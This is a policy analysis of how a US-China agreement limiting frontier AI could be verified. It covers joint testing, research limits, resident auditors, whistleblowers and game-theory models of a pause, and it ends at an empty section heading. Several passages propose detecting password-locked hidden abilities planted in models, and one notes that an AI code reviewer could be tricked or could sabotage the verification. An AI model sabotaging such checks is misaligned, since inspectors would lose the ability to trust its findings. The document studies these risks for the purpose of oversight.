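The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. That year, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore also ran a joint exercise on Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights were already public. These tests showed that friendly governments can agree on methods and that willing companies will give them access, but not that a rival could rely on the results. Scher and Thiergart observed at the time that outside testing depended almost entirely on trusting developers not to cheat.

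The exchange that Bessent announced on 10 November is more modest. The Straits Times reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That does not commit either side to give the other access to a model or to run a joint test, so it would provide no evidence about any particular model.

Comparing methods is still worthwhile because two honest institutes could rank the same models differently just by asking different questions. Li and colleagues found that using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a model's awareness score by up to 0.08, while the best and worst of their 12 models were only 0.13 apart.

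The two governments could go further at little risk by testing a model whose weights are already public. A neutral laboratory would prepare 40 versions of it and train 20 of them to hide a harmless stand-in for a forbidden ability behind a password. American and Chinese teams would work separately to examine all 40, first by asking them questions and then by retraining them. If both teams found nearly all of the 20 and wrongly flagged few of the others, the adviser could recommend a clause that pauses a training run when a test reveals a forbidden ability. She still shouldn't recommend raising the cap on compute when a test finds no forbidden ability, because the experiment would have shown only that the teams can find an ability somebody put there.

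## Checking limits on AI research

Even if inspectors could account for every chip, a cap on compute would gradually become less effective, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million hours of chip time to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.84 million hours on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is roughly right, better methods saved about 90% of the chip time.

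The parties could keep lowering the cap as methods improve. They could also try to slow the improvement, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft treaty. It would restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers train outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. A treaty body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work.

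Such limits are harder to check than a cap, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas.

### How many chips an idea needs

A team could have developed about half of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list with eight H100s, which fit in one server. The draft treaty would leave even a cluster twice that size unmonitored, so this work could have escaped inspection.

Researchers must also test the ideas they find. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, described this work to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. Dean likes to try ideas at a thousandth of full scale and scale up the promising ones. Shazeer reckons that even a brilliant idea that seems certain to work has about a 2% chance of succeeding, and that experiments at the largest scale don't get any faster.

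Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a test at a thousandth of full scale would use 10^21 FLOP. At the rate of useful work assumed earlier, 16 H100s would finish it in less than two days, so a hidden team could try about 200 ideas a year. At Shazeer's odds, about four would work, but the team would need larger experiments to be sure which ones.

Some ideas also become more valuable with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. But these experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, tiny by today's standards, so a patient team with little hardware might notice that an idea's advantage was growing and guess that it would keep growing.

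*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for caution. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large models because their employers were building ever larger ones. If a treaty stopped models from growing, researchers would presumably look for methods that suit small models instead.

A shortage of chips probably wouldn't prevent discoveries, but it would make it harder to tell which ones matter and to build a powerful model with them. A hidden team would need a large cluster to do either, and under most plausible agreements the largest clusters would be monitored.

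### Twenty-eight ways to check

Aaron Scher, the lead drafter of that treaty, catalogued 28 possible mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. They fall into four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | A small team leaves few traces |
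| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, registration of research plans | Staff may do the work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for unfamiliar methods, screening of what people ask models to do, lists of approved models | Undeclared chips |
| Spread of methods | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or copied, guarding existing algorithms and data | Delays a violator without revealing one |

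Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their costs and benefits, and has not tested them. Five, including all three in the last row, aren't verification in the usual sense. Some of the mechanisms are doubtful, such as polygraphs, which the CIA requires for its staff although scientists have not established that they work for screening.

Interviews look more practical. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors would have to see 20 people each working day to interview all 5,000 once a year. Officials from a researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct, though their presence might discourage the researcher from talking.

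### Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers

An employee of a secret project can tell inspectors that it exists and where it is, information that satellites and chip records may never reveal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report financial wrongdoing with 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that runs a secret AI laboratory is unlikely to pay a fine, so the parties to an agreement would have to fund the rewards themselves.

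The draft treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. One precedent is a 1992 American law that set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology.

These protections would work best against a company that was cheating without its government's knowledge. If the government itself is cheating, its promise not to retaliate is worth very little, and asylum helps only people who can leave the country. The government might also intercept messages to the inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests having all employees visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out. That would be difficult at a company like TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

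Fear can silence people even without a hostile government. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believed it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, a treaty should list exactly what an employee may tell an inspector, because people who are unsure what they may say will tend to keep quiet.

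The scheme would intrude little on privacy, since most researchers would never have to deal with it. It might still attract malicious accusations, and governments may dislike paying one another's citizens for secrets because this would look very much like recruiting spies.

### Auditors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The draft treaty would similarly place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. They could attend meetings, read plans and ask why a team wants to run an experiment, since the reason may not be clear from the code alone.

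AI companies began trying something similar in the autumn of 2026, though to assess safety rather than to enforce a ban. Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would miss things. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months.

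Apollo's terms with OpenAI, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show what can go wrong with reporting. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The confirmation rule would not work for a treaty auditor, because a company that was breaking the treaty would decline to confirm what its employees had said.

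Treaty auditors could avoid part of this dispute by sending a short finding to the treaty body instead of publishing a report, but they would still learn a great deal. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Proposed safeguards include having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Neither would do much to stop an auditor employed by a rival government from passing secrets to it. If his job is to check that nobody has found a better training method, he may be the first foreigner to learn of one, and he could report it from memory.

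The treaty body should pay its own auditors so that they don't depend financially on the labs they inspect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. The treaty body should also expect researchers to be more guarded when a foreign official can read their notes. Some may drop legitimate ideas that are close to the treaty's limits.

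### Letting an AI read the code

Scher ranks AI review of code first among ways to check declared organisations. An AI system would read all their code, experiment logs and research documents, and send inspectors only findings relevant to the treaty, such as a warning that some code contains a new training algorithm. Programmers already use AI tools to find bugs and security flaws in code, but nobody has yet shown that such a tool can reliably recognise forbidden research.

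The review might fail if the company does the real work in files that the reviewer never sees, or writes code that tricks the reviewer. The reviewer might even sabotage the verification. New methods are also hard to recognise before anyone knows how well they work. Several of Barnett's 36 innovations are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and their code could easily pass for routine engineering.

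False alarms would also add up. If staff and AI agents at a large company made 10,000 code changes a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to examine 100 permitted changes a day. Each examination would show a human inspector some of the company's code, which the automated review was supposed to prevent.

A narrower version looks more promising. Inspectors would use the same kind of review only on training runs at large declared clusters, where they would look for unregistered methods. A team could still invent a method on a hidden server, but inspectors could catch the team when it tried to scale the method up at a monitored site. They would not need to review most small experiments.

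### How much research would continue

Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. A large drop is plausible because most researchers want legal jobs and most investors avoid illegal projects.

How much researchers could achieve in breach of the limits depends heavily on who they are and where they work. If 5,000 people do the important work today and 1–10% of them carried on, that would be 50 to 500 people. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. A government that gathered 150 well-chosen people in a secret laboratory could have a complete frontier team, even though 500 people scattered among universities and homes might achieve little.

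A ban that leaks could still be very useful. Suppose that at full effort, better methods cut the compute needed for a capability tenfold in a year. If a share e of the effort remains, a simple model gives the time for the same improvement as

1 year / e^λ,

where λ is 1 if each researcher's work adds fully to everyone else's, and lower if they duplicate one another. With 10% of the effort left, the improvement takes ten years if λ is 1, and about three years if λ is 0.5. With 1% left, it takes 100 years or ten. Even on the least favourable of these figures, the parties would have three times as long to revise the cap.

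The calculation assumes that research effort means human effort, which is becoming less true.

### When AI systems do the research

A secret project that uses AI systems to do research needs fewer people, so fewer people might report it. If each member has a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so is 95% for a project of 150 people and 18% for a project of ten. A government could lower the chance further by choosing the ten for their loyalty.

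AI systems that do research are easy to copy. The draft treaty limits the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would exclude the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples, but not a smaller model that was good enough at research.

It is unclear how much a crowd of AI researchers could achieve without many chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort F as a combination of compute K and labour L:

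F = (γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ measures how easily labour can replace it. If γ is one half and labour increases 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises about 330-fold when σ is 2.58, but by only 8% when σ is 0.1.

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are almost that far apart. They got 2.58 when they counted compute directly and roughly zero when they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. They had only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed.

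If the higher estimate is right, a violator with a few chips and many copies of a good model could improve methods quickly, so limits on research would have to cover very small sites. If the lower estimate is right, chip controls would be mostly sufficient. Even then, a strict cap would shrink full-scale experiments, making them easier to hide.

Automation makes some monitoring easier to accept because, as Scher points out, close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. This argument is convincing for agents working inside an AI company. It is less convincing for a model that also serves the public, because screening every request for forbidden research means having software read millions of private conversations.

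The parties could instead try to keep models from becoming good at AI research. One of Scher's examples is to limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data. The world would then go without the better coding assistants that training on more code would produce.

### Whether such limits are acceptable

A serious objection to limits on research is that governments would gain the power to question scientists, search their offices and read their work. They would use this power mostly on people who obey the law, while a secret military laboratory carried on. Scher himself warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

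In the United States, some limits might also be unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that using a classification scheme to block publication of AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such bans unlawful unless the government can show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A prediction about superintelligence may not meet that test.

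In 1979, the US government persuaded a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The episode shows that a court may block publication when the danger is concrete, but that the information may still get out.

Supporters can reply that scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. In 1940 physicists outside Germany held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had mismeasured graphite and spent the war trying to use heavy water, which they never had enough of. Secrecy among a few dozen people may have slowed a rival, though much of the delay came from the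 Germans' own mistake.

A better approach is to restrict less research. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a licensing system for training, with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal. An agreement could therefore license large experiments, review training runs on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods, and protect whistleblowers, while leaving papers, theory and small experiments alone. This would not stop a team with one server from finding new methods, but inspectors have no good way to stop that anyway, and trying would do the most harm to privacy and scientific freedom.

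### Trials in consenting companies

An AI company could start by testing reviewers on its own old code changes, since it knows which ones made training much cheaper. Outside auditors and an AI reviewer could go through a year of those records without knowing which changes had worked, and mark the ones they would have stopped. The AI reviewer would have to be a model trained before that year, or it might recognise the important changes from later publications. The results would show how many important changes the reviewers would have caught before the company scaled them up, and how many harmless ones they flagged for each important one they caught.

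In a second trial, volunteers would develop a harmless stand-in for a forbidden method while the auditors looked for it. The volunteers could split the code among several projects, use personal laptops or have AI agents do the work. Some of the auditors would try to smuggle out a planted secret, so that the company learned how their access might expose its secrets. The organisers should run the trial once with 20 volunteers and again with two volunteers and many agents, and compare how long the auditors take to notice.

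If the reviewers in the first trial missed most of the important changes, a ban on particular methods would be unenforceable even at companies that cooperate, and the parties would have to rely on licensing by size. Good results would support the use of resident auditors and code review at declared companies, but would not apply to a laboratory that never let the auditors in.

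## Whether each state gains from joining, and for how long

Even if inspectors could check every promise in an agreement, a government would join only if it expected to do better by joining than by racing. That expectation would have to last, because a state can leave or cheat if racing later looks better. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when states would join and keep to an agreement.

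### A game with two states

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives numbers for a game in which two states each decide whether to pause or continue their most advanced AI work. Each state values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4, and loses both in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 40% if both continue. Continuing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If only one state continues, it gets all the control; otherwise the two share it equally.

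If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives the other results:

| | The other state pauses | The other state advances |
|---|---|---|
| A state that pauses gets | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| A state that advances gets | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause (a payoff of 2.5 each) to a race (1.0 each), but each does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. Without a way to detect cheating, they therefore race.

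A greater danger would change the game. Keep the other numbers, but let the chance of catastrophe be the same whether one state advances or both do:

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone advances | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to an advance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 34% | Advance | Advance |
| 34% to 70% | Pause | Advance |
| Above 70% | Pause | Pause |

Between 34% and 70%, neither state gains by cheating if it believes the other will pause, so an agreement mainly has to assure each state that the other will. Above 70%, each state would pause even if the other raced.

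Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find similar cases with a more elaborate model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize. In their model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

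Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest if governments think losing control of AI would be bad enough. There is little evidence that governments are coming to think so. It includes open letters and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but voters' fears don't show what a defence ministry believes. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

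### What rivals know about each other

In the simple game, neither state knows or cares how far ahead the other is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which the size of the lead matters. Each state divides its effort between speed and safety. The winner then uses the technology, and if it put too little effort into safety, it may cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

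Learning a rival's strength can make this race safer or more dangerous. If the two discover that they are far apart, they compete less. If they discover that they are close, both cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is strongest when a small lead is enough to win. In the extreme case, where the state that performs better always wins and both know each other's capability, the chance that the leader causes a disaster is

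1 − (capability gap / enmity),

or zero if the gap is larger than the enmity. Enmity, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a state minds losing to this particular rival. If enmity is 0.9, a gap of 0.6 gives a 33% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.3 gives 67%.

When luck matters more, openness about capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does. The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of secrecy. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had over 1,000 by 1965.

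This bears on whether the United States and China should exchange lists of their chips. By the counts discussed earlier, the five largest American technology companies own more than ten times as much AI computing capacity as all known Chinese customers. An exchange would confirm a wide gap, which in this model should calm the race. The lists would be more dangerous if they revealed near-equality and the agreement then collapsed. (The model contains no agreement, so it can't show how much disclosure helps the parties to keep one.)

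### How a follower catches up with a paused leader

Gan's main contribution is to connect the payoffs of such a game to the time it takes to cheat. He considers a leader and a follower that is six months behind. He measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering of machine learning, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's progress each month is

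own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The second part is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader through channels such as published research. Gan sets the diffusion rate, δ, at 10.6% a month, so each month the follower gains about a tenth of the remaining gap through diffusion. At the start, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. The follower's own research grows as it gets more chips and better models.

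Diffusion weakens as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. In a simplified case, the leader stops when it is 100 units ahead, and each month the follower gains 3.4 units from its own research and 13% of the remaining gap through diffusion. The follower starts at 16.4 units a month, a pace that would close the gap in about six months. But after six months it still has about 32 units to go, and diffusion supplies only about four a month. A leader six months ahead at the follower's starting pace could therefore stop for a year before the follower draws level.

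In a joint pause, the gap that inspectors can see stays the same, but both sides keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years.

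The response window is the catch-up time minus however long the leader needs to restart its own programme.

### What monitoring must achieve, and what it may cost

A cheat that the other side catches within the window gets no advantage, because its rival restarts and the two end up racing. In the example, the cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of catching it in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

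p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that p has to be at least 32%. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of catching it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). They therefore need

m ≥ 0.383 / w.

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and each state has to pay for it. Gan sets the price at 27 × m. Since a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, neither will pay for more than m = 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is possible only while the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either side gains from the agreement. In the example, that requires a window of at least 6.9 months. With no delay in restarting, the results are:

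| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Discoveries per month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Cooperation works until month 18.9 at the latest, or month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart.

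In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8. The agreement doesn't fail at that point, because a state that cheats from then on no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends. Doubling the cost makes an agreement unaffordable even on the first day. An adviser should therefore treat research on cheap inspection as part of the diplomacy, because it affects whether an agreement is possible.

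The parties could also move the last date later by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the pause safer and more valuable to both, and in Gan's example it moves the last date to month 25.5.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan says his payoffs are illustrative and that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. Some of the payoffs strongly affect the result. The game treats AI development as an expense that a pause saves, but a government is more likely to see it as a source of growth. If the economic benefits of advancing cancelled out its extra cost, the gain from a joint pause would fall from 1.5 to 0.9, and the window would have to be almost 27 months instead of 6.9. Under that assumption, the two states could never agree.

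The risk figures are also much lower than those in the scenario from which Gan takes his timings. In that scenario, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, judges the chance of catastrophe to be 75% if a single country proceeds at full speed. In Gan's model, the chance rises to 80% if the follower races as well.

Greater danger can make cooperation harder. At these odds, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, so the follower doesn't believe its threat to restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation then works until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the pause is worth so little that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

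Monitoring just strict enough to make cheating unprofitable would still let 68% of attempts succeed. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each state 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it. A government that only wants to deter a rational rival from cheating could accept the lower standard, but one that fears even a single successful breakout should require the higher one.

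Gan assumes, without deriving it, that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. If that period also shrinks as chips accumulate, the last date could move to month 12.4. He also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by overtaking the paused leader, but in his calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the top of the capability scale first.

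The price of monitoring covers only resources, not the danger that inspectors reveal a state's secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a major reason why arms control is rare. Suppose each state counted that danger as a loss of 0.5, a made-up figure, taken on joining. The pause would then be worth 1.0 more than a race instead of 1.5, the states would need a window of 10.3 months, and cooperation would end a little before month six.

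The precise dates are therefore poor forecasts. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, since it held in every variation Gan tried that had a window at all. A government should not assume that a pause is stable just because nobody's models are improving.

### Plan A and the five-year pause

The best-known detailed proposal for a US-China agreement needs much longer than 19 months. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario that the group calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. It delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the team gives the plan a 5–20% chance of happening and still sees about a 15%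 risk of catastrophe if it does.

Plan A lets the world keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then building with flammable material. Computing capacity would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway period of AI-driven research about five times as fast. On that estimate, if the plan broke down in 2033, superintelligence would follow 25 times as fast as after a breakdown in 2030. After a breakdown in 2040, it would follow about 600 times as fast, and progress that would have taken a year after a 2030 breakdown would take less than a day.

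Gan's calculation is slightly more favorable to Plan A in one respect. Under the plan, most of the growth comes before the pause, and from 2034 capacity rises by only about 60% a year, whereas in his example it quadruples each year. Using the slower rate in his follower equation, with his other inputs roughly unchanged, moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to somewhere between four and five and a half years, which is about what Plan A needs.

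Two other features of the plan shorten the window again. It pauses at a level where Gan assumes AI makes research ten times as productive as at the start of his scale. It also brings the rivals closer together, because China's share of the world's computing capacity rises from 8% before the deal to 20% in 2040, while the American share falls from 80% to 35%. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's computing capacity, relying on its own research, catches up in six months, which is too quick for an agreement at his baseline cost of monitoring. Because Plan A makes new algorithms public, China might not be behind at all.

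Plan A can't depend on detection and a restart alone, so it adds the threat that each side will destroy the data centres of any side that cheats.

Forethought suggests stopping the growth of chips first and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, if the follower's research capacity didn't grow, its catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause, at about 15 months with his other inputs. One drawback is that better software can leak to secret projects more easily than hardware can. Another is that models may be easier to supervise if they improve by using more computation instead. Stopping chip growth first is still the better way to start, because governments could bring more chips into use if they changed their minds, but would have to destroy chips if they had built too many. If some research evades the limits, however, secret improvements in methods will shorten the window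 even when the number of chips is fixed.

### How far behind China is

Gan takes his six-month gap from the AI Futures Project, which judges it to be four to eight months. Published measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. An online discussion headed *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* is about a US government evaluation from May 2026. One commenter points out that only the US government can run some of the tests, and thinks a Chinese evaluation might reach the opposite conclusion.

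Part of the disagreement comes from how people convert model scores into a lag in months. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. Scaling01's blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three ways to estimate the lag: counting from the nearest earlier model that scored higher, counting from the nearest that scored lower, or fitting smooth lines through both sets of scores. The first two give estimates that are too long or too short.

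The choice can matter as much as the gap itself. Epoch AI reports that models with public weights have trailed closed ones by four months in 2026, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress at the average rate. (This is a comparison of open and closed models, which is different from a comparison of China and the United States.)

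The most important quantity for an agreement is how fast China would advance if the United States stopped, and none of these measurements captures it. A US halt would slow China greatly if China mostly learns from American work. If China mostly relies on its own research, it would close a seven-month gap in little more than seven months.

Gan's follower may be too weak, judging by chip counts. The follower does as much research on its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its own chips, while known Chinese customers own about 8% as much computing capacity as the five largest American companies. When Gan tested a follower of roughly that strength, the last workable date fell from month 18.9 to month 8.

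Researchers could narrow this down from public records. For each important training method since 2023, they could find out when an American company first used it, when anyone published it and when a Chinese company first used it. If Chinese companies usually adopted methods only after publication, diffusion would matter most, and a pause of a year or more would look safer. If they often used methods first or developed them independently, the adviser should plan for a pause of months.

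### What the two governments want

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to slow down. Kratsios doesn't want the dialogue to drift into global governance, Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and Chinese officials have voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their draft treaty doesn't yet exist.

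This may show how the two governments see the payoffs, but it doesn't show that a pause would be against either state's interest. Suppose a government believes the risk of catastrophe is 10% whatever anyone does. In Gan's game, a joint pause then saves it only 0.6 in costs, and the temptation to cheat is much greater. The states would need a response window of about four years. Two governments with this view would refuse an agreement even if inspections were fairly cheap. A better inspection device wouldn't change that, but evidence about the danger might.

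Governments act less consistently than they speak. The US government has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, though a government determined to win above all else would presumably keep them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that the US government, too, has not always acted as if it were in a race.

### The case for seeking a lead instead

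Some Americans would rather stay ahead than negotiate. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after a public call to prohibit it. Amodei is more sympathetic to slowing down, but according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down, and that the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely.

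A lead is useful for safety as well as for power, because the leader can use it to pause and do safety research. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, which falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months to do this research. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%, so cooperation adds very little. Pausing alone also requires no inspectors and no promises from Beijing. Better security would let the leader pause for longer, since halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower adds about three months to the time the follower needs to catch up.

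This is a good argument for protecting algorithms but a much weaker one for refusing to negotiate. The leader can use its lead to pause only once, for at most 12 months, whereas a joint pause can continue, and after 24 months the chance of catastrophe is down to 7%. The leader also has to recognise when to stop and then do so, just when its models are becoming most valuable. Barnett and Scher add that a national project would have to avoid war, keep control of its own AI and turn a technical lead into a decisive one, among other things. They also note that nobody has settled how to measure the lead.

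All of these percentages hold only if the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the capability scale. If the danger continues until both get there, the leader's solo pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe and the 24-month joint pause leaves 79%. Neither strategy looks adequate in that case, and the leader would help most by sharing its safety research with the follower.

### Who else has to join

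Gan's game has two players, and a real agreement would affect many more. Whether the others matter depends on how long it lasts. With the part of his model that leaves out diffusion, one can estimate how long an outsider would need to reach the paused frontier, if its computing capacity doubled every six months like everyone else's:

| Outsider's computing capacity, compared with the leader's | One year behind | Two years behind |
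|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 months | 21 months |
| 1% | 31 months | 37 months |

The United States and China could probably ignore most outsiders during a one-year pause, but not during a five-year one. They could ignore an outsider for less time if it learns from published work, and for longer if it can't buy more chips.

The second point gives the states that supply chips unusual influence. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are not close to building the most powerful models, but outsiders can't easily expand without them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* treats this as a strength, because the important chip companies and factories are in the United States, China or states that depend on them. That dependence might persuade a government to sign an agreement, but it is less clear that the government would enforce it carefully for years while its largest company lost sales.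 Nobody has worked out what these states would want in return, and an adviser should ask them before the two large powers settle the terms.

Under Plan A, the rest of the world's share of computing capacity rises from 12% before the deal to 45% in 2040. This gives those states a strong reason to join, but it also means that more states could break out by themselves, and the others would have to watch each of them.

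The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the obvious precedent for sharing benefits, gave states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most of these states accepted partly because they were visibly far behind, which made a race look futile. Argentina and Brazil held back even though they had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which was much more hostile towards its rivals, built them.

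Gan's model gives a rough idea of what such a bargain could achieve between the two main parties. Suppose the leader would win 60% of the control in a race. The follower then has less to gain from a pause and more to gain from cheating, and cooperation ends at month 2.9. If the leader gave the follower benefits worth 0.36 for as long as both complied, a joint pause would be worth 2.5 to each. Cooperation would then last until about month 17, and the leader would still be better off than in a race.

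The form of the payment matters as much as its size. A state with an inspected reactor is still some distance from a bomb, but a state cheating on an AI agreement could use chips and model weights directly. If the United States paid China in chips, it would strengthen China's research and shrink the response window. Money, or access to finished models in monitored data centres, would avoid most of that problem, though Beijing may not want to depend on services that Washington can switch off. If Beijing would accept only chips, the adviser should work out how many months of warning her country would lose with each shipment before agreeing to any.

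## What follows when a breach is suspected

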